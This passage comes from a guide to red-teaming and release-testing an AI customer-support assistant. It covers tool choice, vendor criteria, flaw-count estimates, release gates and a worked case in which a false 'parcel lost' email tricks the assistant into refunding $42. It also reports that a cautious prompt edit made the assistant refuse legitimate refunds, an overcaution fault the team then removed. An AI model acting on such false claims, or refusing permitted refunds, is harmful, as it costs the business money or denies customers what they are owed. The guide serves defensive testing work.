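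Logs are another risk. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses the Lilli case alongside one in which databases of recorded interactions, including voice recordings, were left unsecured. Such a mistake exposes more data when a product logs every conversation for training or quality control. OWASP's guide recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional application testing because the two are more effective together than either is alone.

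### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two tools find mostly the same flaws, there may be few left for either to find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the fish in one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the shop runs two tools, and staff confirm 24 flaws from tool A and 18 from tool B, with 12 in common. The team now knows of 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different flaws. Tool A found 12 of tool B's 18, or two thirds. If tool B's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, then tool A has found about two thirds of the total, N:

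24 / N = 12 / 18

N = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

An estimated six flaws remain unknown. With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise even if the assumptions hold. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval that extends to about 43 flaws in total, so the number still unknown could be from none to 13.

The assumption of a fair sample fails when the tools share attacks. A prompt in both tools tends to find the same flaw twice, which increases the overlap. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimated total falls. In the extreme case, the shop runs two copies of one scanner, and both find the same 24 flaws. The formula then gives 24 × 24 / 24 = 24, which implies that no flaws remain, however many the scanner missed. This is another reason to compare the prompts in the two logs first.

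The estimate can also be too low when both tools have the same blind spots. If both connect only to the chat window, they could find 24 and 18 flaws, with 12 in common, whether the email route contains no flaws or 40. The estimate of 36 covers only flaws that both tools had a chance of finding.

Two very different tools cause the opposite error. If one specialises in leaks and the other in refunds, they will share few findings, and the formula will give far too large a total. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners checked 61,990 add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners examined different features and applied different rules, so the small overlap isn't evidence of a vast number of undiscovered flaws. The flags were also unconfirmed, and different tools may raise entirely different false alarms.

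The team should therefore count only confirmed findings, grouped by cause. Ten prompts that exploit the same missing permission check count as one flaw. It also helps to run each tool several times and pool the results before comparing tools. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), AI models reviewed the same code for weaknesses in five identical runs. Of the 158 findings that matched one from Snyk's own conventional code scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, and some of the unstable findings may be false alarms, but a single run clearly misses some of what such a tool can report.

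When two tools agree on two thirds of their findings, the team should check whether the tools are alike before concluding that few flaws remain. People searching separately may find few of the same flaws. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held software flaws each year, although those are flaws in ordinary software and a yearly rate isn't directly comparable with the overlap between two scans. Flaws may also remain after a tool stops finding new ones. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, one method kept finding flaws after competing methods had levelled off.

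### What to automate and what to leave to people

Incomplete tests still catch known failures cheaply. A scan cost roughly $15 in Erez and colleagues' study, about the same as 15 minutes of a professional's time at the rate Lin and colleagues give. If a developer rewrites the system prompt and an old flaw returns, a saved test can reveal it the same day. Automated tests can also repeat 300 refund attempts after every change, which would be impractical by hand.

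Known attacks are also the ones many attackers use. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on forums. A prankster who wants the shop's assistant to swear will probably paste in something he found online. A tool can try the same text before he does, and repeat it enough times to estimate how often it works.

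People's time is better spent on work that a tool cannot do or that nobody has yet specified. At the shop, this would include:

- **Looking for new routes to a harm.** Someone who knows the business tries to obtain an undeserved refund by any combination of chat, email and orders. The tester needs access to all three and several days, since some tricks depend on what the assistant reads later.
- **Judging specialised replies.** Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but less reliably in fields such as medicine. If a customer asks whether a product is safe with her medication, a pharmacist should assess the answer.
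- **Testing other languages and cultures.** Microsoft's team tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Its resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, but the team wasn't sure that this would hold for languages with less training data. A fluent speaker can also notice an insult that a translated test would miss.
- **Talking to the assistant as a distressed customer.** Someone whose order for a funeral has not arrived may get a reply that breaks no rule and is still cruel. Microsoft's team works with experts in psychology and medicine on guidelines for such conversations, and recommends that testers be able to stop when the material disturbs them.

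The team can check this division of work against its escape rate, which *After Cheap Discovery* defines as the share of flaws that people first discover in production. For each of these flaws, the team should ask whether the cause was an unconnected entry point, an untested harm, a missing attack or a mistaken evaluator, because each needs a different fix. A low escape rate is reassuring only if somebody is looking for flaws in production, because the rate leaves out flaws that nobody notices, such as a wrong refund.

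## Choosing a tool

Once a team knows what its tests miss, it can look for a tool that fills those gaps. It can find many candidates in OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a public directory with 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones. The directory lists 39 entries under red-teaming and 110 under testing and evaluation, and many of the rest are runtime filters or monitoring software. OWASP states that the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement, so the team still has to judge the quality of the products itself.

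### What OWASP and CSET advise buyers to ask

In February, OWASP (2026) published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers tell thorough testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. It divides the systems a vendor might test into simple and advanced. Simple systems include chatbots and assistants that search a company's documents. Advanced systems include agents that call tools, groups of agents that work together, and products that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data.

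A vendor needs different skills to test simple and advanced systems. According to Help Net Security, OWASP expects vendors to test simple systems with long hostile conversations, impersonation, attacks on retrieval, and repeated attempts. For advanced systems, vendors should also test what carries over between sessions and whether a user can manipulate an agent into calling an administrator's tools.

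The German firm usd considers this division too broad. Its *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) points out that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. The shop's support assistant, for example, looks like a chatbot but can issue refunds, so a buyer who judged it by appearance would ask vendors the wrong questions. usd also finds the criteria too favourable to automated tools and too narrowly focused on AI. The firm sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in both criticisms, though the Lilli case supports the second.

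According to OWASP, a strong vendor runs multi-turn tests that someone else can reproduce, writes custom tests that find something new, and explains in its reports what a technical failure would mean for the business. A person should verify the most severe findings. Weak vendors present a stock collection of jailbreaks as original work, or promise one-click testing or complete coverage.

OWASP also wants vendors to report measurements that a buyer can check. For a chatbot, these include how often jailbreaks succeed, how often attacks get past the filter, and how severe the leaks are. For an agent, they include the rate of unsafe tool calls. OWASP warns against scores that come without an explanation of how severity is calculated or how to reproduce a result. If a vendor gives the shop's assistant 83 out of 100, the team can ask the vendor to share the log and recalculate the score from it.

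CSET's questions begin with the buyer's own team, including whether its testers can operate the tool. A graphical interface suits people who don't write code, but it is often rigid and awkward with large amounts of data. A command-line tool runs big tests quickly but is harder to customise. A programming library allows almost anything if someone on the team can write the code. CSET also asks whether the team cares more about depth or breadth, and whether the developers made the tool for a single project or intend to keep updating it.

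The table below combines the two sets of advice and lists evidence the shop could request. The questions about exit and full cost go beyond both sources.

| Criterion | What to ask | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Can the tool reach the assistant by chat, email, attachment and order record? | A harmless message through each route, visible in the staging logs |
| Fit with the threat model | Which of the team's listed harms does it test? | The number of attack cases for each cell of the coverage matrix |
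| Evaluator accuracy | How often does it miss a success or raise a false alarm? | Both error rates for each category, with the labelled replies behind them |
| Raw logs | Can the team read everything the tool sent and received? | An exported log with whole conversations and tool calls |
| Replay | Can the team repeat an attack after a fix? | A finding that the team reruns without the vendor's help |
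| Maintenance | Who adds new attacks, and how often? | Dates of recent releases, and what each one added |
| Data retention | Who receives the prompts and replies, and for how long do they keep them? | Contract terms, including the names of any outside model suppliers |
| Cost | What will a year of testing cost, including staff time? | An itemised bill and a record of hours from a trial |
| Exit | What can the team take with it if it leaves? | Attack cases, criteria and results that open in other software |

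Target access and data retention are best treated as pass-or-fail questions, because no other strength makes up for failing either. Under OWASP's criteria, a vendor should give specific answers about how it isolates sensitive prompts, who can access them, and whether outside model suppliers receive them. Using fictional customers protects the real ones, but the log of a successful scan still contains the shop's system prompt and a list of working ways to cheat the shop.

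Teams can easily overlook how they would leave a tool until it closes. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its service for testing model outputs, and recommended Promptfoo instead. In its guide, OpenAI explains how to recreate prompts, test cases and scoring rules by hand. It warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model judge, before relying on it. A team could do this quickly if it already had its own labelled replies; otherwise, it would have to label some first.

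### A trial with planted flaws

A vendor's answers and demonstrations can show that a tool works on some system. To find out whether it works on the shop's assistant, the team can plant known flaws in a staging copy of the assistant and count how many each tool finds.

1. **Plant the flaws.** A developer who won't run the tools introduces 20 flaws, such as six that allow wrong refunds, six that expose another customer's data, and eight spread over the other three harms. One might remove a permission check, and another might put an old returns policy back in the search index. Flaws that the team has fixed in the past are good choices because developers may well repeat them.
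2. **Check each flaw by hand.** The developer records the entry point, the steps and how often they work. If one flaw hides another, the two should go in separate copies. For example, if every customer can read every order, a subtler leak of addresses adds nothing.
3. **Give each tool the same conditions.** Each tool gets identical copies, accounts and documentation, two days of one person's time and $200 of model calls. The person who sets up the tools shouldn't know where the flaws are. If a vendor's engineers help, their hours count too.
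4. **Hide the source of each report.** Someone copies the reports into a common form, with only the input, the entry point and the claimed harm, and shuffles them. Otherwise a reviewer who likes one tool may try harder to confirm its findings.
5. **Confirm the findings.** Reviewers try to reproduce each report and apply the written failure criteria. A flaw that works 30 per cent of the time would fail five attempts in a row about 17 per cent of the time, but ten in a row only 3 per cent. Reviewers should therefore make at least ten attempts before rejecting a report.

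If a tool can't reach a flaw because it has no way to send email, that flaw counts as missed, since the shop would miss it too. The team should still record the reason, because a developer may be able to connect the tool to email later.

Suppose the shop tries two tools, and reviewers average 30 minutes per report. Recall here means the share of planted flaws that a tool finds, and precision means the share of its reports that reviewers confirm.

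| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Recall | 70% | 55% |
| 95% interval for recall | 48–85% | 34–74% |
| Reports confirmed | 21 of 60 | 13 of 15 |
| Precision | 35% | 87% |
| Time spent on triage | 30 hours | 7.5 hours |

Tool A has more confirmed reports than planted flaws found because some reports repeat an earlier one or describe a flaw that nobody planted. The team should separate these, because a duplicate adds no information and a flaw the team didn't know about may be the most valuable result of the trial.

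Tool A found three more planted flaws than tool B, but their recall intervals overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so the team should also compare the tools flaw by flaw. The comparison would favour tool A most if it found all 11 flaws that tool B found and three more. Even then, if the tools were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time. If tool A alone found five flaws and tool B alone found two, that chance would be 45 per cent.

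A larger trial could settle the question, but if the tools kept disagreeing at that five-to-two rate, the team would need about 120 planted flaws for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and few product teams will plant that many. A trial with 20 flaws is enough to eliminate a tool that finds only three, but too small to rank two decent tools by recall.

The difference in precision is much clearer. Assuming the reports are independent, the 95 per cent intervals are about 24 to 48 per cent for tool A and 62 to 96 per cent for tool B. Tool A's 39 false alarms took 19.5 hours to dismiss, and tool B's two took one hour. Triage of all reports took 22.5 hours longer for tool A. At $60 an hour, the professional rate in Lin and colleagues' study, the extra time costs $1,350 for one scan.

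Tool A may still be the better choice. If one of the flaws that only tool A found would let a stranger obtain customers' addresses, $1,350 is a small price for finding it. The cause of each tool's failures also matters. If tool A exports its logs, the team may be able to cut its false alarms by scoring the saved replies with a better evaluator. If tool B missed its nine flaws because its attacks are weak, the team may be unable to fix that.

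### What planted flaws cannot test

People can plant only the flaws they can imagine or remember. If nobody at the shop has thought of hiding an instruction in a gift message, nobody will plant that flaw, and the trial can't show which tool would have found it. A recall of 70 per cent on planted flaws therefore doesn't mean that tool A will find 70 per cent of the assistant's real flaws.

Planted flaws also tend to be ordinary bugs, because removing a permission check from code is much easier than giving a model a subtle weakness, such as acting on a well-written lie about a courier. A trial made up mostly of missing checks would favour the tool that is better at finding ordinary bugs. A developer can imitate a model weakness by adding a careless sentence to the system prompt, but the result may be easier to exploit than a natural weakness.

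A trial of a few days also can't show whether the vendor will add tests for attacks that emerge next year. The team can judge that only from the release history and the contract. Before renewing, it can rerun the trial with new flaws, because a vendor who has seen the old ones could have tuned the product to find them.

### Open-source tools, commercial products and services

Open-source tools have no licence fee, and anyone can read their attacks and evaluators, but a team still has to pay for the work needed to use them. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT doesn't model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution. The shop would have to write code to reset the orders and compare the payment record before and after each run. If that took a developer two weeks, it would cost about $4,800 at the same hourly rate.

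A tool that runs on the team's own computers may still send data elsewhere. Promptfoo advertises that its evaluations run entirely locally and that prompts never leave the user's machine, but most of the models it works with need an account with an outside supplier. If the target, the attacker or the judge is one of those models, its supplier receives the text. So the shop should ask where each model runs, even when the tool is free.

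The vendor of a commercial product normally maintains the attacks and answers questions, which suits a team with no developer to spare. However, the vendor may not let the buyer see the attacks or the evaluator's instructions, which makes it hard to tell whether a second product repeats the first one's tests. Under OWASP's criteria, versions that run on the customer's own servers are important for sensitive environments.

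According to usd, hired specialists do creative, context-related analysis that automated tools can't yet provide. The firm is advertising its own work, but Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products also suggests this. Few consultants will work for free, so a full trial is rarely practical. The shop can ask for an old report with the client's details removed and the names of the people who would do the testing. It can also leave three planted flaws in the staging copy during the paid work and reveal them at the end. Finding two of the three would prove little, but if the specialists missed an easy flaw in the email route, the shop should ask whether they tested email at all.

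The coverage matrix can help the shop divide its budget. Of the 21 cells that the shop decided to test, 15 need tests based on its own orders, rules and tools. A second generic scanner would be almost no help with those. The shop would probably get more from a flexible harness, a developer's time to connect it, and a few days of a specialist's work.

### Who owns the tools

A tool's owner may change during the contract. Besides the purchases of Lakera, SPLX and CalypsoAI, OWASP lists CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea and SentinelOne's purchase of Prompt Security. A larger owner may invest in the product or fold it into a bundle that costs more and does something else. The shop can ask for a contract that requires notice of a sale and lets it end the contract and take its data.

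Some vendors, including Straiker and Alice in OWASP's directory, offer both tools that attack AI systems and runtime filters that block those attacks. Such a vendor benefits when its scanner reports many problems, and again when its filter stops the same attacks in a second scan. Because one company made both products, the second scan is weak evidence that the filter would stop other attacks. A team should test the filter with attacks from another source before buying it.

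Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, whose models it tests. On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the firm and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform for creating and running AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The deal had not yet closed, but a week later Promptfoo announced on its project page that it had joined OpenAI.

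Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they will maintain the open-source tools and keep supporting many providers and models. The MIT licence gives users some protection if that changes, because anyone may copy and adapt the code already released. But the licence doesn't require OpenAI to add new attacks or to keep the connections to its competitors' models working.

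A model supplier that owns a testing tool could train its models to resist the tool's attacks, which would improve their scores more than their security. It could also neglect attacks that its own products fail to resist. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either with Promptfoo, and OpenAI has good reason to want the tool to find flaws, since it can then fix them before they harm customers. Microsoft and Meta already had the same conflict of interest, since they also make both language models and tools for attacking them. Of the tools described so far, only Inspect avoids this conflict, because a government body makes it.

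The conflict matters most when a team uses the tool to choose between suppliers. If Promptfoo ranked an OpenAI model above an Anthropic one, the shop should repeat the comparison with attacks from another source and a judge model from a third company, and label some replies by hand. The conflict matters much less when the shop compares two builds of its assistant on the same model, because any favouritism would affect both about equally.

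### Who pays for the advice

Security vendors also help to fund and write OWASP's guidance. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* lists HiddenLayer, Straiker, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks, among others. According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logo in each document the project produces, along with other publicity, but no influence over how the project is run. OWASP's *Project Governance* lets anyone contribute, and most proposals pass if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. It has detailed rules for votes and appointments but none on conflicts of interest.

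The roles overlap in practice. In *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*, Modalavalasa (2026) describes himself as an active contributor to the project and notes that Straiker, where he is chief architect, appears in all three of its new market guides. Straiker's sponsor entry advertises "99% detection accuracy" but omits the test data and false-positive rate a buyer would need to interpret that figure. An appearance in an OWASP guide, or an OWASP badge on a vendor's website, is therefore no evidence that a product works.

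Fujitsu is another new sponsor. Its head of data and security research told OWASP that the company is developing its own scanner for LLM vulnerabilities. Anyone relying on the two scanner studies by Fujitsu researchers should know about this competing product.

Other buyer's guides have closer ties to sellers. NSS Labs worked with F5, AWS and Microsoft to develop *AI security beyond the model*, which lists questions to ask vendors and warning signs to look for. F5 owns CalypsoAI, and AWS and Microsoft sell their own filters. Questions suggested by a seller can still be useful, but the buyer should also consider which ones a seller would leave out, such as how to cancel. OWASP's criteria are easier to trust when the shop can check them itself. For example, if a vendor claims that customers can replay an attack, the shop can try replaying one from the trial.

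## Running the tests in the release process

Each test result applies to one build of the assistant, which developers may change several times a day. The shop therefore needs a schedule that states when each test runs, how long it may take, who reads the result and what stops if the result is bad.

### A schedule for the support assistant

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues and automated tests check before anyone merges it into the main code. The shop could run a few tests on every pull request and larger sets less often:

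| Run | Trigger | Size | Time limit | Owner | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Any pull request that touches the assistant, its prompt, tools or search settings | 400 forged requests sent straight to the permission and refund code; 30 regression cases, three attempts each; 30 legitimate requests | 10 minutes | The developer who made the change | A failed code check blocks the merge. A successful attack on the model means running the nightly set before merging |
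| Nightly | 2 a.m., whether or not anything changed | 800 attack cases, one attempt each; every regression case ten times; 200 legitimate requests | 3 hours | The quality engineer on duty | The engineer opens a finding, and the next release waits if a gate fails |
| Campaign | A new tool, entry point or model, and at least twice a year | 300 newly generated cases that a person has read; five days of human testing | Two weeks | The security lead | An unrepaired severe finding blocks the release |
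| Production | Continuous | A rule check on every refund; 100 random conversations and all filter alerts each working day | One working day to review | The engineer on call | The engineer can switch off the refund tool or restore the previous build |

The first test run has to be short because a developer is waiting for it. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox does this for Dash, its assistant for searching a company's documents. About 150 carefully chosen queries run on every pull request, with results in under ten minutes. Larger sets run in staging, and an automated judge scores a sample of live traffic. This shows that such a schedule is workable, but the tests measure quality, such as whether an answer cites its source, and not how many attacks the schedule would catch.

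Dropbox's engineers were surprised by how many faults came from edited prompts rather than new models. A one-word change to an instruction could ruin the accuracy of citations. The shop should therefore treat an edit to its system prompt like any other code change, even if a copywriter makes it.

A ten-minute run misses a lot. If an old attack starts working again 30 per cent of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that three attempts will all fail and the test will pass. The nightly run therefore makes ten attempts at each regression case.

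The cost of the nightly run depends almost entirely on the price of one attempt. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, warns that a complex agent run on a leading model can cost $5 to $15, yet his own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. The shop's 1,300 nightly attempts would cost about $39 at 3 cents each and at least $6,500 at $5 to $15 each. A team with expensive runs would have to test weekly or choose its cases much more carefully.

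In the campaign, testers look for attacks that the fixed sets don't contain. The shop can reuse its accounts, test environment and criteria from one campaign to the next, and spend the five days on new attacks. Parloa's *Red teaming conversational AI agents* describes how the company, which sells AI customer-service agents, developed its list of attack types and its evaluation process with one customer so that it could repeat them for others.

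Sampling production conversations often misses rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a false promise, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations in a day has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. DoorDash reports that it went from averaging one piece of employee feedback a day to 2,000 automatically graded sessions. A sample that large would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one false promise, though the grader would still have to recognise it. Refunds are easier to check because code can compare every one with the payment record.

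### Changes that start outside the code

Some changes never pass through a pull request. Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example in which an agent routes 93 per cent of support tickets correctly on Monday. The supplier then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the agent routes 71 per cent correctly, which the company learns from its customers.

The shop can reduce this risk by asking for a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, so that the model changes only when the shop chooses. It should also link each kind of outside change to a set of tests:

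| Change | How the shop notices | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates a model under the same name | The nightly run, or the supplier's notice | The nightly set |
| The supplier retires the model | A retirement notice | The nightly set on old and new models, then a campaign |
| Staff edit a help article | The publishing system starts a test | False-promise cases on that subject, and a check that the search returns the new text |
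| Someone raises the refund limit or gives a tool more permissions | An alert from the permission system | All code checks, and every case that uses the tool |
| A supplier updates the runtime filter or the judge model | The version number in the logs | Attacks and legitimate messages for a filter; hand-labelled replies for a judge |

Testing should start earliest when a model is being retired, because the replacement may follow instructions differently and the team will need time to rewrite the prompt and test again before the old model disappears. Automated tests make this much easier. DoorDash says a full regression test took more than six hours by hand and now takes about 20 minutes. The company used the automated test when it replaced the model behind its agent, and reports that responses became 35 per cent faster with no loss of quality.

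New tools are easier to plan for because the shop adds them itself. RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May, is a framework for running attacks on agents as ordinary automated tests. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* quotes the founder of Microsoft's AI red team saying that developers can add a safety test in the same pull request as the new tool or data source. If the shop requires this test before merging, no new tool can reach customers with an empty column in the coverage matrix.

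When a result gets worse for no obvious reason, the traces can help the team find the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing how often the agent takes each action before and after the change, over many runs. For example, the assistant might have checked the courier's record before 95 per cent of its refund requests last week but before only 60 per cent today. The team would then know to investigate the missing checks, which a fall in the overall pass rate would not reveal.

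### Two kinds of release gate

Ordinary code enforces some of the shop's rules. The refund code rejects anything over $50 without an employee's approval, and the order system should return a customer's records only to that customer. A release gate for these rules can require every test to pass, because correct code rejects the same forbidden request every time.

Other behaviour, such as never insulting a customer, depends on the model. Because the model's replies vary, a release gate for this behaviour needs a maximum attack success rate and enough attempts to measure that rate.

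Suppose the shop ignores this distinction and blocks a release whenever any of 500 attempts to get forbidden content succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.2 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The gate would block 12 or 13 out of 20 releases, even if the assistant never got worse. Developers would soon stop reading the reports or ask for permission to ignore them. The rule also gives teams a reason to test less thoroughly, because with only 50 attempts it would block the same build about 10 per cent of the time.

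The opposite mistake can be more expensive. Suppose five of 500 forged refund requests get through, and the team accepts this because its limit is 1 per cent. Those five may be the only requests in the set for orders paid for by gift card. The refund code then has a bug that affects every gift-card order, and anyone who discovers it can use it every time.

Sometimes the team wants a guarantee for behaviour that only the model controls. In NVISO's deliberately vulnerable chatbot, for example, the model's instructions alone determined who could fetch documents. A perfect score on a few hundred attempts wouldn't make that rule reliable. Developers have to write a permission check before the strict gate can cover the rule.

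Kulkarni and colleagues describe a similar division at Dropbox. Some yes-or-no checks stop a change, and numerical measures have limits, such as a maximum response time. Scores for tone go only on a dashboard. However, one of the yes-or-no checks is whether citations are present, which depends on the model's output. Missing citations may be rare enough at Dropbox for this to work, but a team whose model occasionally omits one would have the same problem as the shop.

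### Setting the limit

The limit should reflect the harm a successful attack could do, and someone responsible for the business should agree to it. The shop might accept an attack success rate of up to 2 per cent for forbidden content, where a prankster gains only a screenshot. Limits borrowed from other tests are often far too generous for security testing. *Microsoft Open Sources RAMPART and Clarity* gives an example policy in which an action must be safe in at least 80 per cent of runs, which would allow up to one attack in five to succeed. In an example in Chromium's *Prompt Evaluation*, a quality test for programming assistants passes if five of ten runs do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a test that passes 85 to 95 per cent of the time "flaky but acceptable". That may be reasonable when testing whether answers are helpful, but in a security test it would let between one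 attack in 20 and about one in seven succeed.

A test can also be too small to show whether the assistant meets the limit. Bhardwaj therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. He calculates a 95 per cent interval for the rate and gives a pass or fail only if the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. In his example, an agent must succeed in at least 85 per cent of its runs, and it succeeds in 90 per cent. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

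Applied to the shop's limit of 2 per cent, with 500 different cases attempted once each, the same method gives these verdicts:

- **Pass:** no more than 3 successful attacks.
- **Inconclusive:** 4 to 16.
- **Fail:** 17 or more.

The build with a true rate of 0.2 per cent now passes 98 per cent of the time, whereas the zero-tolerance gate blocked it 63 per cent of the time. A build with a true rate of exactly 2 per cent passes about 1 per cent of the time.

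### A rule for reruns

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of AI agents to flaky tests because their results vary in the same way. In ordinary software, the usual cause is a fault in the test, such as a slow network, so many teams rerun a failing test. Datadog's *Auto Test Retries* describes a feature that repeats a failing test until it passes or runs out of retries.

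Attack tests are meant to catch occasional failures, and retries can hide them. If an attack works half the time and the system retries a failed test up to five times, the test will pass 98 per cent of the time. Even if the attack works nine times in ten, the test will pass 47 per cent of the time.

The shop still needs a way to resolve inconclusive results. It could write the following rule into the same repository as the tests, so that changing it requires a review:

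1. The first batch is 500 cases. A pass or a fail is final for that build.
2. If the result is inconclusive, the team runs one more batch of 500 different cases, which it has kept in reserve.
3. The team adds the two batches together. The build passes if no more than 11 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, and otherwise fails.
4. After a failure, only a change that addresses a diagnosed cause earns a new test. Otherwise a developer could alter a comma, call it a new build and try again.
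5. The team may repeat an attempt that produced no verdict because of a crash or time-out, but it records how many there were. If more than 2 per cent have no verdict, someone has to find out why before the result counts.

Under this rule, the chance that a build passes depends on its true attack success rate as follows:

| True rate | Passes the first batch | Passes in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | Almost always |
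| 1% | 26% | 71% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% |

The second batch mainly helps builds that are well within the limit. A build with a rate of 1 per cent still fails 29 per cent of the time, and the only fair way to reduce that is to test more cases. These figures assume that attempts are independent.

Bhardwaj also describes a sequential test, which checks the results after every attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough. He reports that this needed 78 per cent fewer runs in his experiments. The method is well established in statistics, but he was evaluating his own software, and one of his worked examples is too optimistic. It gives about 34 runs to detect an agent that has got worse, whereas his formula gives about 54. The shop's two-batch rule uses more attempts but is easier to explain to a manager with a release deadline.

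Findings stay open even when a release passes the gate. Three successful attacks in 500 are within the limit, but someone should still read all three, because one might have produced a kind of insult that the shop would never tolerate.

### Setting this up in Promptfoo

Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* shows how to connect the tool to common continuous-integration services. In its examples, quality tests start when a pull request changes the prompts or the test configuration, and an attack scan runs once a day. A team can save the results as a web page for people or a structured file for other programs, and can label each run with the code version it tested.

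The shop would have to adapt these examples. The pull-request tests won't start if a developer changes a tool's permissions in a file the trigger doesn't cover, so the shop should add those files to the trigger. The sample commands also download the latest version of Promptfoo each time, so an update to its attacks or grading instructions may change the result overnight for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The shop should specify a version and update it deliberately.

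According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, a single failed test makes the whole run fail unless the team sets a lower pass rate. That default suits tests of rules that code enforces. For tests of the model's behaviour, the shop should use a separate job to export the counts and apply its own limits.

Promptfoo's documentation includes a sample gate that requires a 95 per cent pass rate, but its formula divides passes by passes plus failures and leaves out errors. The tool also has an optional time limit for the whole run, and it counts unfinished tests as errors. If the shop plans 500 tests and time runs out after 100, with 96 passes and 4 failures, the formula gives 96 per cent and the release passes the gate although 400 tests never ran. The gate should therefore check the number of completed tests before the pass rate.

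Saved replies cause a similar problem. The documentation suggests storing them for up to 24 hours to save money, but a reply saved yesterday won't reflect a model update the supplier made last night. The shop should switch this feature off for its nightly run. Promptfoo can also rerun only the tests that failed last time, which helps a developer who is fixing a flaw but breaks the rule above if the new result replaces the old one.

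To repeat known attacks, the shop should save the generated tests to a file and rerun that file. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that adds earlier failures to new scans, but the feature mixes them with new cases and keeps only those it ranks as most relevant, so a particular old attack may be dropped. As of September 2025, the feature also read its history from a database on the local machine, so a test server that starts each job on a clean machine would have no history to use.

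### One finding from report to retest

Suppose a hired specialist emails the shop's assistant to say that the courier has confirmed her parcel is lost. The parcel is still on its way, but the assistant refunds her $42.

In her report, she records the build, the email, the trace and the entry in the test payment record. Without the trace, nobody could tell whether the assistant checked the courier's record and ignored it, or never looked.

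To reproduce the problem, an employee who didn't write the report resets the staging copy and sends the email 20 times. The assistant issues the refund seven times (35 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 57 per cent). The same claim also works in the chat window. Requests above $50 still wait for approval.

**Severity.** Any customer with an order can make the claim without technical skill and repeat it for every order. The live payment record contains three refunds from the past month, worth $96 in total, for parcels that the courier later delivered. The loss is small so far, but the trick is easy to share, so the security lead rates the finding as high severity. She switches off automatic refunds for lost parcels and requires a fix before the next release.

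**Repair.** A developer changes the refund code so that it checks the courier's record itself. The code now sends the request to an employee unless the record lists the parcel as lost. He also adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to distrust what customers say about deliveries.

**Regression cases.** The team keeps three sets of tests. The first sends forged refund requests for parcels in transit directly to the refund code, which must hold them all for approval. The second contains the original email and five rewordings. The third contains messages from invented customers whose parcels really are lost. Braintrust (2026), which sells software for storing and running such tests, recommends recording the expected safe behaviour, source, severity, affected feature, owner and conditions for rerunning each case. A developer who breaks a test a year later will need to know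 why it exists, although the advice also helps Braintrust sell its product.

Rewordings of an attack matter because a fix may block only the reported wording. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes the framework as a way to turn attack findings and real incidents into lasting tests, and Microsoft's incident-response team has used it. *Microsoft Open Sources RAMPART and Clarity* adds that incident responders need to test a fix against variants of the original attack.

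In the retest, someone other than the developer runs all three sets. The refund code stops every forged request. The assistant still sends a refund request in 15 of 60 attempts with the six emails, but the code holds each one for approval, so no money leaves the shop.

The repair also makes the assistant refuse some legitimate requests. Before the repair, it completed 57 of 60 refunds for parcels that were really lost. Now it completes 41, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The traces show that it often refuses without calling the refund tool, because of the new sentence in the prompt. The developer removes the sentence and keeps the check in the code. In another full run, the assistant completes 56 of 60 legitimate refunds, and the code still stops every false claim. The security lead closes the finding and switches automatic refunds back on.

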